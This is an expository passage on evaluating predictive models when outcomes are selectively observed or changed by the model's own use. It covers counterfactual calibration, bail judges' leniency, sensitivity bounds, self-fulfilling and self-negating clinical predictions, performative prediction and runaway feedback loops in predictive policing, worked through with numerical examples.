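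Suppose a hospital treats 100 pneumonia patients with asthma and 900 without it. All the patients with asthma get intensive care, and 5 of them die. The others get ordinary care, and 90 die. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest is calibrated, and testing it on new patients who receive the same care would confirm this. But suppose 20 of the 100 patients with asthma would have died under ordinary care. If the hospital used the scores to decide who could safely go without intensive care, it would choose the patients with asthma first, even though their risk without it is twice that of the others.

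The model's predictions are accurate for outcomes under past care but wrong for what would happen if the hospital withheld that care. Ordinary validation data contain no patients who could show the error.

### Calibration under a specified treatment

To state what the hospital needs, let A be the treatment a patient received, and let Yᵃ be the outcome the patient would have if given treatment a. A model is calibrated under treatment a when

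E[Yᵃ | f(X) = s] = s

for every score s. The score of 5% for patients with asthma is calibrated under intensive care. Under ordinary care, the calibrated score would be 20%. For a bank, the treatment is the loan, and Yᵃ is whether the applicant would default after receiving it.

Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, list three conditions under which data on past patients determine these rates:

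1. **Consistency.** A patient who received treatment a had the outcome Yᵃ. This fails if the same entry in the records covers different treatments, for example if "intensive care" can mean either a ventilator or closer monitoring.
2. **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment had no connection with what their outcome under treatment a would be. An unmeasured confounder breaks this condition.
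3. **Positivity.** Patients with every combination of features had some chance of receiving treatment a. This is the overlap condition.

If all three hold, the hospital can estimate the rate at each score with the same weighting as for approved loans. Each patient who received treatment a counts 1/P(A = a | X) times.

The hospital with 100 asthma patients fails the third condition because none of them received ordinary care. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), Guerdan, Coston and colleagues argue that this condition is often reasonable, because people usually consult a model about uncertain cases and handle the obvious ones through another procedure. But that reasoning does not apply if the training data include the obvious cases and people use the model on them.

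Suppose that doctors at a second hospital give some asthma patients ordinary care, depending on how badly they are struggling to breathe.

| Breathing difficulty | Patients | Received ordinary care | Deaths under ordinary care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| All | 200 | 100 | 10 (10%) |

If the hospital recorded breathing difficulty, weighting gives 6/0.2 + 4/0.8 = 35 deaths among 200 patients, so the estimated risk under ordinary care is 17.5%. If the hospital did not record it, every patient appears to have had a 50% chance of ordinary care, and the estimated risk falls to 10%. Most of the severe cases are missing from the ordinary-care group, but without a record of breathing difficulty, the data don't show this.

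Boyer and colleagues allow the final model to leave out some of the features that the weights need. The second hospital could therefore record breathing difficulty for a study and then build a tool that uses only age and asthma. Patients with the same age and asthma status would get the same score whether their breathing difficulty was mild or severe, and that score could still be calibrated under ordinary care.

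Boyer and colleagues apply their methods to heart disease. Some people in a long study start taking statins, which lower their risk, so a model trained on everyone's outcomes describes a mixture of treated and untreated people. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe statins needs to know the risk without them. Boyer and colleagues show how to estimate a model's squared error, AUC and calibration curve under a chosen treatment, even if the model has the wrong form. For squared error, they also give an estimator that combines a model of treatment with a model of the prediction error and needs only one of them to be correct. They leave such an estimator for the calibration curve to future work.

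The treatment can also change how well the records measure the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues re-examined data from a medical care programme that used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. Among patients without high need, 37% of those outside the programme had high costs, compared with 64% of those enrolled, probably because closer supervision cost more. A model calibrated to predict high costs among enrolled patients would therefore overstate how many of them had high need.

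### Judges who differ in leniency

If cases are assigned to decision-makers at random, a case that one would reject may go to another who approves it, so its outcome can be observed. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used this idea to study bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Their data cover 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, whom a judge had to either release or jail before trial. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, so the team trained boosted decision trees to predict this outcome.

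Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The predictions for released defendants were close to the observed rates, although for the riskiest 1% the model predicted that 62.6% would fail to appear and 56.3% did. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants in this group. This comparison does not show what the jailed defendants would have done. They may have been riskier than their records suggested, because judges see things the data omit, such as a defendant's demeanour.

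Which judge hears a case in New York depends mostly on who is working that day. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, defendants' recorded features had no apparent connection to the judge's leniency. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and each of the other four fifths released between 6.6 and 22.3 percentage points fewer.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method they call contraction, which they present in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Suppose lenient judges release 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of the 900 miss a court date. Strict judges hear 1,000 similar cases and release 800, of whom 95 miss one. To compare the model with the strict judges:

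1. Start with the 900 defendants whom the lenient judges released, since all their outcomes are known.
2. Rank them by predicted risk, and treat the riskiest 100 as if they had been jailed. This leaves 800, as many as the strict judges released.
3. Count the missed court dates among the remaining 800. If 45 of the 100 removed defendants missed one, 75 are left.

At the same release rate, 75 defendants miss a court date under the lenient judges and the model together, compared with 95 under the strict judges. The comparison uses only the outcomes of defendants who were released.

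Kleinberg and colleagues made such comparisons for each of the four stricter groups. On average, these judges' jailing rate was 13.0 percentage points higher than the most lenient group's, and their defendants missed 18.7% fewer court dates. Jailing defendants in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points. With the full 13.0-point increase, it would have cut missed court dates by 32.9%.

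Random assignment makes the two groups of defendants comparable, but crediting the model with the improvement also requires assuming that the lenient judges were not unusually good at spotting hidden risks, because the method keeps all their decisions to jail someone. The team tested this assumption by training a model only on defendants released by the lenient judges and applying it to those released by the stricter judges. If the lenient judges had been better at jailing people with hidden risks, the predictions would have been too low for the stricter judges' defendants. But predicted and observed rates were similar across the whole range of risk.

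The method is also limited to release rates lower than those of the most lenient judges, so it provides no evidence about the 17.1% of defendants whom even those judges jailed. No amount of data would remove this limit, and a calibration curve for all defendants would still lack these people's outcomes.

### Releasing people whom judges had jailed

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a policy that would rank all defendants by predicted risk and release those with the lowest risk. This policy would free some people whom judges had jailed, so the team had to fill in their outcomes using those of released defendants with similar records. This method assumes that judges had no useful information that was missing from the data. On this assumption, the policy could either reduce missed court dates by 24.7% at the same release rate or reduce the number of people in jail by about 42% with no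 increase in missed court dates.

The paper gives the example of a gang tattoo that judges can see but the data omit. If judges never release young people with such tattoos, data on the young people they do release will understate the risk of releasing the others. The team repeated the simulation under a worst case in which everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed would miss a court date if released. The reduction in missed court dates fell to about 14%, which is 58.3% of the original estimate, and the reduction in jailing fell to about 19%, which is 44.2% of the original estimate. The policy still did better than the judges because most of its benefit came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes are therefore known.

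Another test suggests that much of the unrecorded information judges saw was not useful. The team trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded features, then ranked defendants for release by their predicted chance of being released. This rule did much better than the judges. If the unrecorded facts had mostly helped the judges, removing the influence of those facts should have made the decisions worse. Facts that sway a judge without predicting the outcome are not confounders, so this result makes the first model's calibration among jailed defendants more plausible. But the result describes judges on average, and some may still have used unrecorded facts well.

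In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. The researchers found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did at least as well as the algorithm, so an analyst cannot assume that information missing from the data is worthless in every judge's cases.

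### From several decision-makers to one estimate

Differences in leniency between judges can also narrow the range of possible rates at a given score. Suppose defendants with a score of 30% are randomly assigned to a lenient or a strict judge.

| Judge | Released | Missed a court date, among released | Released and missed a court date, among all | Possible rate if everyone were released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
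| Lenient | 80% | 30% | 24% | 24% to 44% |
| Strict | 50% | 24% | 12% | 12% to 62% |

Both rows describe the same kind of defendants, so the true rate must be in both ranges, which overlap between 24% and 44%. This range needs no assumption about what the judges knew.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when such data give an exact answer. They treat the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. If D is 1 for released defendants and 0 for the rest, and Z identifies the judge, their formula is

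P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

where Cov is the covariance and Y is the outcome if released. With two judges, this is the difference in the fourth column of the table divided by the difference in the second:

(24% − 12%) / (80% − 50%) = 40%

If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would release, plus some others, then 40% is the rate among those others. They make up only 30% of the defendants, but the formula applies their rate to all of them.

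That step requires an assumption about effect modifiers, which here are hidden facts that change how much a defendant's chance of release depends on the judge. Chen and colleagues assume that, among defendants with the same recorded features, the difference in the chance of release between judges is uncorrelated with risk. The assumption holds if the lenient judge is 30 percentage points more likely than the strict one to release a defendant of any kind. It usually fails if the judges agree about the safest and most dangerous defendants and disagree only about those in between.

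Suppose both judges would release the same 50% of defendants, only the lenient one would release another 30%, and neither would release the remaining 20%. If r is the rate among that last group, the true rate is

0.5 × 24% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × r = 24% + 0.2r

This equals 40% only if r is 80%. If r is 60%, the true rate is 36%, and the formula is 4 points too high even with unlimited data. (This example also violates another of the theorem's assumptions, that everyone has some chance of release whatever the hidden facts.)

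Chen and colleagues prove that, given their other assumptions, the formula is correct if and only if the assumption about effect modifiers holds. They consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong, and derive the tightest possible bounds for cases where an exact answer can't be identified. Both approaches need cases to be randomly assigned to decision-makers. A bank that sends its most difficult applications to its most senior loan officers would not meet this requirement unless it recorded what made the applications difficult. Release also has to mean the same thing whichever judge grants it. If lenient judges release more people but require electronic monitoring, their cases do not show what would happen without monitoring.

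### Bounds on a model's performance

A range of possible default rates also leads to a range of possible errors for any model. In the loan example, one model gives the group a score of 5% and another gives it 9%. The first has the better Brier score on the approved loans. Among all applicants, the better model is the one whose score is closer to the true default rate, so the second model is better if that rate is above 7%. With Γ = 3, the rate can be anywhere from 3.4% to 9.3%, so the bank cannot tell which model is better.

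*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), by Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, develops general methods for calculating such ranges. The analyst sets a limit on how far the average outcome can differ between selected and unselected cases with the same recorded features. The odds limit Γ is one way to do this. Another is to assume that rejected applicants default at one to two times the rate of similar approved ones, which gives a range of 5% to 7.5% for the group. The paper recommends reporting bounds on both the predicted risks and the model's performance, and justifying the limit with knowledge of the field or the study's design, such as the random assignment of judges.

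Mansouri applies the odds limit to a model's largest errors, which he measures by conditional value-at-risk, the average loss among a chosen share of the worst cases. One example is the model that scores everyone at 5%, with squared error as the loss, averaged over the worst 10% of cases. Each default has a loss of 0.95² = 0.9025, and each repaid loan has a loss of 0.05² = 0.0025.

| | Default rate | Average loss, all cases | Average loss, worst 10% |
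|---|---|---|---|
| Approved loans | 5.0% | 0.048 | 0.45 |
| All applicants, lowest possible | 3.4% | 0.033 | 0.31 |
| All applicants, highest possible | 9.3% | 0.086 | 0.84 |

The range for the worst 10% is ten times as wide as the range for all cases, because the same uncertain defaults are averaged over a tenth as many people. If the bank rejects any model whose tail loss exceeds 0.5, this model passes on the approved loans but may fail badly on the full set of applicants.

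Mansouri proves that his ranges are as narrow as the assumptions allow, since every value inside them is consistent with both the records and the limit. He adds a margin for statistical error at each end, which shrinks as the sample grows, but the range itself stays the same width. To calculate a valid margin, the analyst also needs bounds on the errors in estimating each applicant's chance of approval and the default rate among similar approved applicants. Those bounds have to hold even for kinds of applicants the bank rarely approved.

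### Is the limit arbitrary?

All these ranges depend on Γ, which the analyst has to choose. In the loan example, the highest possible default rate is 7.3% with Γ = 2 and 19.7% with Γ = 10. A bank that wants a reassuring answer can pick a small Γ, and no one can disprove that choice using the outcomes of approved loans.

A common reply is that analysts can benchmark the limit using variables they did measure. *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (Ek and Zachariah, 2025) describes the standard way to do this. Analysts remove a recorded feature, as if it were hidden, and calculate how large a limit would have been needed to allow for it.

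The earlier example, in which 2% of approved salaried applicants and 14% of approved self-employed ones defaulted, shows how this works. The bank rejected 50 salaried and 350 self-employed applicants. If employment was the only thing that mattered for both approval and default, the rejected applicants would have defaulted at a rate of

(50 × 2% + 350 × 14%) / 400 = 12.5%

compared with 5% for the approved ones. The odds are 2.7 times as high. For a similar group of applicants, Γ = 3 would therefore allow for a hidden fact that matters slightly more than employment does. This is easier to discuss with a loan officer than an abstract ratio of odds.

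The benchmark and the limit must refer to the same odds. Ek and Zachariah apply their limit to the odds of receiving a treatment (here, approval) rather than the odds of the outcome (default). The approval odds are 9 for salaried applicants (450 to 50) and 1.5 for all applicants (600 to 400), a ratio of 6, so the limit would have to be 6 if employment were hidden. An analyst who compared a limit of 3 on approval odds with the benchmark of 2.7 for default odds would wrongly conclude that the limit was large enough.

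McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, make the benchmark part of the limit itself. (They use "calibrated" for a comparison with measured variables, which has nothing to do with the calibration of probabilities.) Their assumption is

U ≤ ΓM

where U is the amount of hidden confounding and M is the amount due to chosen measured variables. In their version, Γ = 2 means that hidden facts may matter up to twice as much as those variables. The analyst can then account for the fact that M is only an estimate, which can make the conclusions look either more or less secure than a comparison with a fixed number would.

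McClean and colleagues also explain how a benchmark can mislead. Removing one feature at a time understates the importance of features that carry similar information. If a bank records both an applicant's income and the tax they pay on it, removing either changes little because the other remains, but removing both could change a great deal. The analyst also chooses which features to compare with, and choosing weak ones makes any limit look generous.

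The more serious problem is that a benchmark measures recorded facts, while the limit concerns unrecorded ones. No calculation on the approved loans can show that the letters matter less than employment. The letters could easily matter more, since a loan officer has the most reason to look for other evidence when the recorded features leave the case in doubt. The benchmark calculation also assumes that the remaining features leave no hidden confounding. Otherwise, the estimate of 12.5% for rejected applicants would be wrong. Ek and Zachariah note that hidden confounding generally cannot be tested for.

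A benchmark can therefore show that a limit is too small to cover even the kinds of facts the bank already knows about, but not that it is large enough. For that, the bank needs outcomes from people it would have rejected. Suppose it approves 100 randomly chosen applicants from the rejected half of the group with the letters, and 13 of them default. Their odds of default are about 2.8 times those of the approved applicants, with an error range of about 1.3 to 4.6. The bank would have evidence for a limit in that range even if it never found out about the letters.

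## When predictions change the outcomes they predict

Past loan and bail decisions determined which outcomes were recorded. Once a model is in use, its scores influence such decisions, and the next model learns from the results. This feedback is called performativity, and it takes three forms. A high score can prompt a treatment that prevents the predicted event. It can also bring the event about, as when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest and the higher payments cause a default. Scores can also decide where people look for new cases, as when police patrol the streets where software predicts crime. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call the first feedback loop self-negating and the second self-fulfilling.

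### A prediction that prevents its outcome

Suppose a hospital's model predicts the risk of a complication after surgery. It scores 1,000 patients at 40% and another 1,000 at 10%, and both scores are calibrated on records from before anyone received preventive treatment. The hospital then starts treating everyone who scores above 30%. The treatment halves their risk, so 200 of these 1,000 patients have the complication instead of 400.

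The score of 40% is still the correct risk for these patients if nobody treats them. But an analyst who compares scores with outcomes will find a gap of 20 percentage points and a lower AUC. A more effective treatment would widen the gap and lower the AUC further.

| | Complications, score 40% | Complications, score 10% | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Treatment halves the risk | 200 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
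| Treatment cuts the risk by three quarters | 100 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With the best treatment, the model looks no better than guessing, even though it has helped prevent 300 complications. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) drew attention to this problem. The more effective a model and its interventions are, the faster the model appears to degrade, and Lenert and colleagues warn that refitting may not be the best response.

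Suppose the hospital refits the model anyway, using records from the period when the treatment halved the risk. The new model scores the high-risk patients at 20%, which is below the threshold, so the hospital stops treating them and their complication rate returns to 40%. A third model, trained on records from this untreated period, scores them at 40% again, and treatment resumes. Each model is calibrated on its own training data and wrong by 20 points as soon as the hospital uses it. Whenever the score is 20%, the hospital fails to prevent 200 complications.

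Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, explain why a model trained to replace a deployed one can misestimate risk. The second model estimates the risk of patients whose doctors can see the first model's scores and act on them. Replacing the first model removes the scores that led doctors to treat those patients, so the estimate no longer applies. They compare this to influenza vaccination. After a successful campaign, the risk of influenza looks low, and a naive analyst might conclude that vaccination is unnecessary.

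### Why repeated retraining may never settle

Liley and colleagues also study what happens when an analyst keeps replacing the model in this way. They assume unlimited data, so each new score equals the observed rate under the previous one. For patients with given features,

new score = h(old score)

where h gives the event rate that results when doctors act on a score. Since a higher score leads to more treatment, h falls as the score rises. It therefore has exactly one fixed point, a score that produces an event rate equal to itself.

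Under their theorem, the scores eventually alternate between two values if the slope of h at the fixed point is −1 or steeper, unless the first score is the fixed point. The scores settle if treatment responds weakly enough to the score and risk responds weakly enough to treatment. The theorem requires smooth responses, so it does not strictly cover a hospital that treats everyone with a score above 30% and nobody below, but the scores alternate there too.

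Suppose instead that doctors respond more gradually, and the share of high-risk patients they treat rises steadily from none at a score of 0% to all at a score of 40%. The event rate is then 40% minus half the score, so its slope is −0.5.

| Model | Score with a 30% threshold | Score with gradual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 20% | 20% |
| Third | 40% | 30% |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% |
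| Fifth | 40% | 27.5% |
| Eventually | alternates | 26.7% |

At a score of 26.7%, doctors treat two thirds of the high-risk patients, and 26.7% of the whole group have the complication. The model is now calibrated while in use, and retraining leaves it unchanged. But the first model, which was off by 20 percentage points, led doctors to treat everyone and kept the complication rate at 20%. Liley and colleagues prove more generally that scores that stop changing with retraining do not necessarily minimise harm for a given treatment budget. They also give an example in which a better method of fitting the model leads to worse observed performance, so a hospital might reject an update that it should accept.

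### Keeping some patients outside the loop

One fix is a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Suppose the hospital holds out 200 of its 1,000 high-risk patients. About 80 of them have the complication, so the estimated risk without treatment is 40%, give or take about 7 points. The hospital can then train its next model on these patients alone.

The hold-out set has the same drawback as random loans to rejected applicants. If all 200 had been treated, only about 40 would have had the complication, so obtaining the estimate results in about 40 extra complications. Liley and colleagues note that the ethics need careful thought.

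The hospital can also keep the first model and add the second to it. It continues to treat everyone the first model scores above 30%, and reads the second model's 20% as the risk that remains after that treatment. Doctors can then decide whether these patients need something more. In a simplified setting with sufficiently gradual responses, Liley and colleagues prove that adding model after model brings everyone towards the same level of risk, though possibly at a very high cost. That part of the paper did not go through peer review.

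The hospital could also include past treatment in the model, but it would need to know who received treatment and why. Liley and colleagues point out that older records alone may not show whether a model's errors come from its own influence or from an unrelated change in the patients.

### A prediction that brings about its outcome

A model can also appear to improve because it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a medical centre that offers radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate.

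Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them lower scores and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. In the example, it does nothing for slow-growing ones. The centre therefore withdraws the treatment from the only patients it helps. With 100 patients of each kind and illustrative survival rates, the results might look like this:

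| | Predicted survival | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model costs 20 patients their lives within six months, yet its AUC rises because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

A calibration test would show a problem, since only 20% of the patients with a score of 40% survive. But if the centre responds by retraining the model, the new version predicts 60% and 20%. It is calibrated, has an AUC of 0.71, and seems to confirm that patients with fast-growing tumours were poor candidates for treatment.

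*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case. A patient has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and a model puts their chance of survival at 9%. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose chance is at least 10%. This patient and others like them die without it, and the retrained model puts the chance of survival for such patients at 0%. If the technology improves in the meantime, the hospital will not find out whether it could now save them.

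The hospital may fail to learn whether treatment would have worked, even when its decision does not change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* also counts as self-fulfilling those cases in which a prediction affects only how the outcome comes about. If a patient would have died with or without ECMO, withholding it does no harm, but the death is not evidence that ECMO would have failed.

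*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, which would keep the deaths without ECMO from dominating the next model. Even then, researchers could not tell how those patients would have fared with ECMO unless some similar patients received it.

### When a rising AUC means harm

A higher AUC can be a good or bad sign, depending on whom the earlier policy treated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze this for a model with one binary feature, such as fast or slow growth. They assume that the earlier policy treated either everyone or no one, that the new policy treats only the group with the higher score, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment then changes, so the change in AUC depends on whether that group's outcomes move towards or away from the other group's.

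| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the best predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the highest predicted risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the highest predicted risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

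The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the surgical example in the last. Among the surgical patients, the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.60 while the number of complications fell by 200.

Under these assumptions, the AUC always stays the same or rises if treatment makes the predicted event at least as likely in both groups. This condition is met when a model predicts survival and the treatment improves survival in both groups. The result does not depend on how well the model ranked patients beforehand, so a good AUC on old data offers no protection. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

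The table is a way to look for harm after a hospital has deployed a model without a proper trial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues do not recommend it for evaluating new models. They prefer to give the model to some randomly chosen doctors and compare patient outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, 50% of patients would survive if their doctors did not have the model, and 40% would survive if they did. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour randomised trials but warn that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

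### Calibration before and after deployment

If good discrimination can hide harm, perhaps good calibration is more reassuring. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove nearly the opposite. Suppose a model is calibrated on the old data and the hospital uses it to treat some groups and not others. The model is also calibrated after deployment if and only if, for every value x of the feature, either

- the treatment of patients with that value did not change, or
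- the treatment has no effect on their risk.

They conclude that a model which stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions.

The proof uses the same simple setting. Let π₀(x) and π_f(x) equal 1 if patients with feature x receive treatment under the old and new policies, and 0 if they do not. The change in their event rate is then

(π_f(x) − π₀(x)) × (risk with treatment − risk without treatment)

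Because the model treats the two groups differently, it must give them different scores, so each score applies to only one group. If the scores match the event rates both before and after deployment, neither group's rate has changed. The product above must therefore be zero in both groups, so one of its two factors is zero in each.

The step that gives each group its own score fails when there are more features. Suppose 200 untreated patients have a score of 50%. Group A and group B each contain 100 of them, and 50 patients in each group had the event. The hospital then starts treating everyone with this score and leaves patients with lower scores untreated.

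| | Patients | Events before | Events after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 50 (50%) | 40 (40%) |
| Group B | 100 | 50 (50%) | 60 (60%) |
| All with a score of 50% | 200 | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) |

The score is calibrated before and after, yet the treatment helped group A and harmed group B. The hospital has good reason to treat only group A, but a reliability diagram would not show that. The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues is correct for a single yes-or-no feature, and they leave other kinds of features to future work. Their broader conclusion, that a model that stays calibrated changed nothing important, does not follow in general.

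A weaker statement holds for any number of features. If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, and the same share of patients gets each score, the total number of events cannot have changed. Harm to some patients must have offset any benefit to others with the same score. A hospital that introduces a model to reduce complications should therefore expect the model's calibration to get worse if complications fall.

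Even this depends on the patients staying the same. Suppose new surgical patients with a score of 40% are sicker in a way the hospital does not record, and 60% of them would have the complication without treatment. If treatment prompted by the score lowers this to 40%, the score looks perfectly calibrated even though using it has prevented a third of the complications.

These results apply to models that predict outcomes under current care. A model calibrated under a specified treatment would give the surgical patients a risk of 40% without treatment and 20% with it, and both risks would stay the same when the hospital treats more people. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such models for intensive care.

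### Performative prediction

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the general problem a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction*. Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed distribution of data. In their framework, the distribution depends on the deployed model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes after its deployment. Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on distribution D. This gives two different goals:

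- A model θ_S is **performatively stable** if it has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) of all models θ. No other model does better on the data that θ_S produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if it has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)) of all models. Here each model faces the data that it produces itself.

Credit pricing shows the difference. Suppose a bank sets interest rates by predicted risk, and each extra 10 points of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add 5 points to the default rate. (The real effect is probably smaller.) One group of borrowers would default at a rate of 10% if the bank gave them a score of 0% and its lowest interest rate. Their default rate is then

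10% + 0.5 × score

Suppose a bank charges higher interest to borrowers with higher predicted default risk, and the higher interest causes more of them to default. If the first model gives a group of borrowers a score of 10%, 15% of them default. Retraining raises the score to 15%, which raises the default rate to 17.5%, and with further retraining both approach 20%. At that point the model is calibrated and retraining no longer changes the score. Half of the defaults are due to the interest rate, but the bank cannot tell this from its latest data.

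A second group would default at a rate of 40% if it were given a score of 0%. Its stable score is 80%. The table compares the stable scores with other scores, using the Brier score as the loss.

| Default rate at a score of 0% | Score | Resulting default rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 20% (stable) | 20% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 40% | 80% (stable) | 80% | 0.16 |
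| 40% | 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

For the first group, the performatively optimal score is 0%. It is 10 points too low, but it has a better Brier score than the stable score because fewer borrowers default, which makes the outcome more predictable. For the second group, the optimal score is 100%, which drives 90% of the borrowers into default and so makes their outcomes easy to predict. These scores are optimal only for the chosen loss, so a bank that wants fewer defaults has to include the harm of a default in that loss.

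*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research that followed. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss is sufficiently convex and the data respond smoothly enough to the model. An optimal model is usually much harder to find, because the analyst has to know how the data would respond to models that nobody has deployed. It is also harder to recognise, because the analyst has to compare it with every alternative, whereas checking that a model is stable only requires retraining it on the data collected after its deployment. In general, neither property implies the other, although under some assumptions a stable model is close to optimal.

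The original framework assumes that the data depend only on the current model, not on earlier ones. In practice, borrowers who default at a high interest rate keep a damaged credit record after the bank changes its model. The survey covers later versions that allow for such lasting effects. It also describes how applicants respond to credit scoring by changing their payment habits to get a better score. A bank can account for the interest rate by including it in the model, but Kehrenberg and colleagues consider this strategic behaviour harder to fix.

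### Recording the prediction along with the outcome

To estimate how much its scores influence defaults, the bank needs to know which score each borrower received. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies a model that uses the old prediction as an extra feature. The bank could use such a model to ask what the default rate would be under different scores.

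Without this feature, the error depends on how far the new scores are from the old ones. In the credit example, if a new model's scores are 20 points lower than the old model's, the default rate will be 10 points lower than the rate estimated from the old data.

Recording the score may not be enough. If the old model always gave the same score to applicants with the same features, the bank cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of the features, which is another failure of overlap. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the effect can still be found, including when the predictions contain some randomness and when the old model was more complex than the true relationship between features and outcomes, so that its scores vary in ways that relationship does not explain.

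The third case is when the predictions take only a few distinct values. Suppose the bank charges one interest rate for predicted risks below 10% and a higher rate above that. Applicants at 9.9% and 10.1% are nearly identical, so if 9% of those just below the line default and 11% of those just above it do, the higher interest rate probably caused the difference. The bank learns about borrowers near the line this way, but it needs further assumptions to apply the result to others.

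### When predictions decide where to look

A prediction can distort the data without changing anyone's behaviour. This can happen when a bank repeatedly retrains its model on loans it approved, or in predictive policing, where software directs patrols using past crime records.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) modelled this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a crime record, and its colour stands for a neighbourhood. To choose where to send a patrol, the police draw a ball at random and put it back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. A neighbourhood with more records therefore gets more patrols.

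Suppose a patrol finds a crime 20% of the time in neighbourhood A and 10% of the time in neighbourhood B. The urn starts with 10 balls of each colour. Ignoring random variation, it develops as follows:

| Patrols so far | Balls for A | Balls for B | Share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 21 | 15 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 152 | 39 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 1,764 | 133 | 93% |
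| 100,000 | 19,155 | 438 | 98% |

If the police allocated patrols in proportion to crime rates, A would get 67% of them. After 10,000 patrols, A gets 93%. By then the police have recorded 14 times as many crimes in A as in the other area, although a patrol in A is only twice as likely to find a crime.

Let p be A's share of the balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in A and in B. Each patrol adds, on average, pλ_A balls for A and (1 − p)λ_B for B. A's share could stay the same only if these additions were in the ratio p to 1 − p, which requires λ_A = λ_B. If λ_A is even slightly larger, A's share grows towards 100%. The difference in crime affects the data twice, once because patrols in A find more crime and again because A gets more patrols.

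The problem occurs even when crime rates are equal. In that case, if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, because crimes found by chance early on determine where most patrols go.

The proposed correction is to discard some finds. When a patrol finds a crime, the police add a ball with probability 1 − p if the patrol was in A and p if it was in B. The average additions are then p(1 − p)λ_A for A and (1 − p)pλ_B for B. Their ratio is λ_A to λ_B whatever the current share, so A's share settles at 67%. Like inverse-probability weighting, this makes a find count for less in a neighbourhood that gets more patrols.

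The correction works only if every neighbourhood keeps some chance of a patrol. It also does not remove bias in the discovery rates. If officers record minor offences in A that they would ignore in B, λ_A is too high, and the corrected urn settles on the wrong share. The urn model also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime itself.

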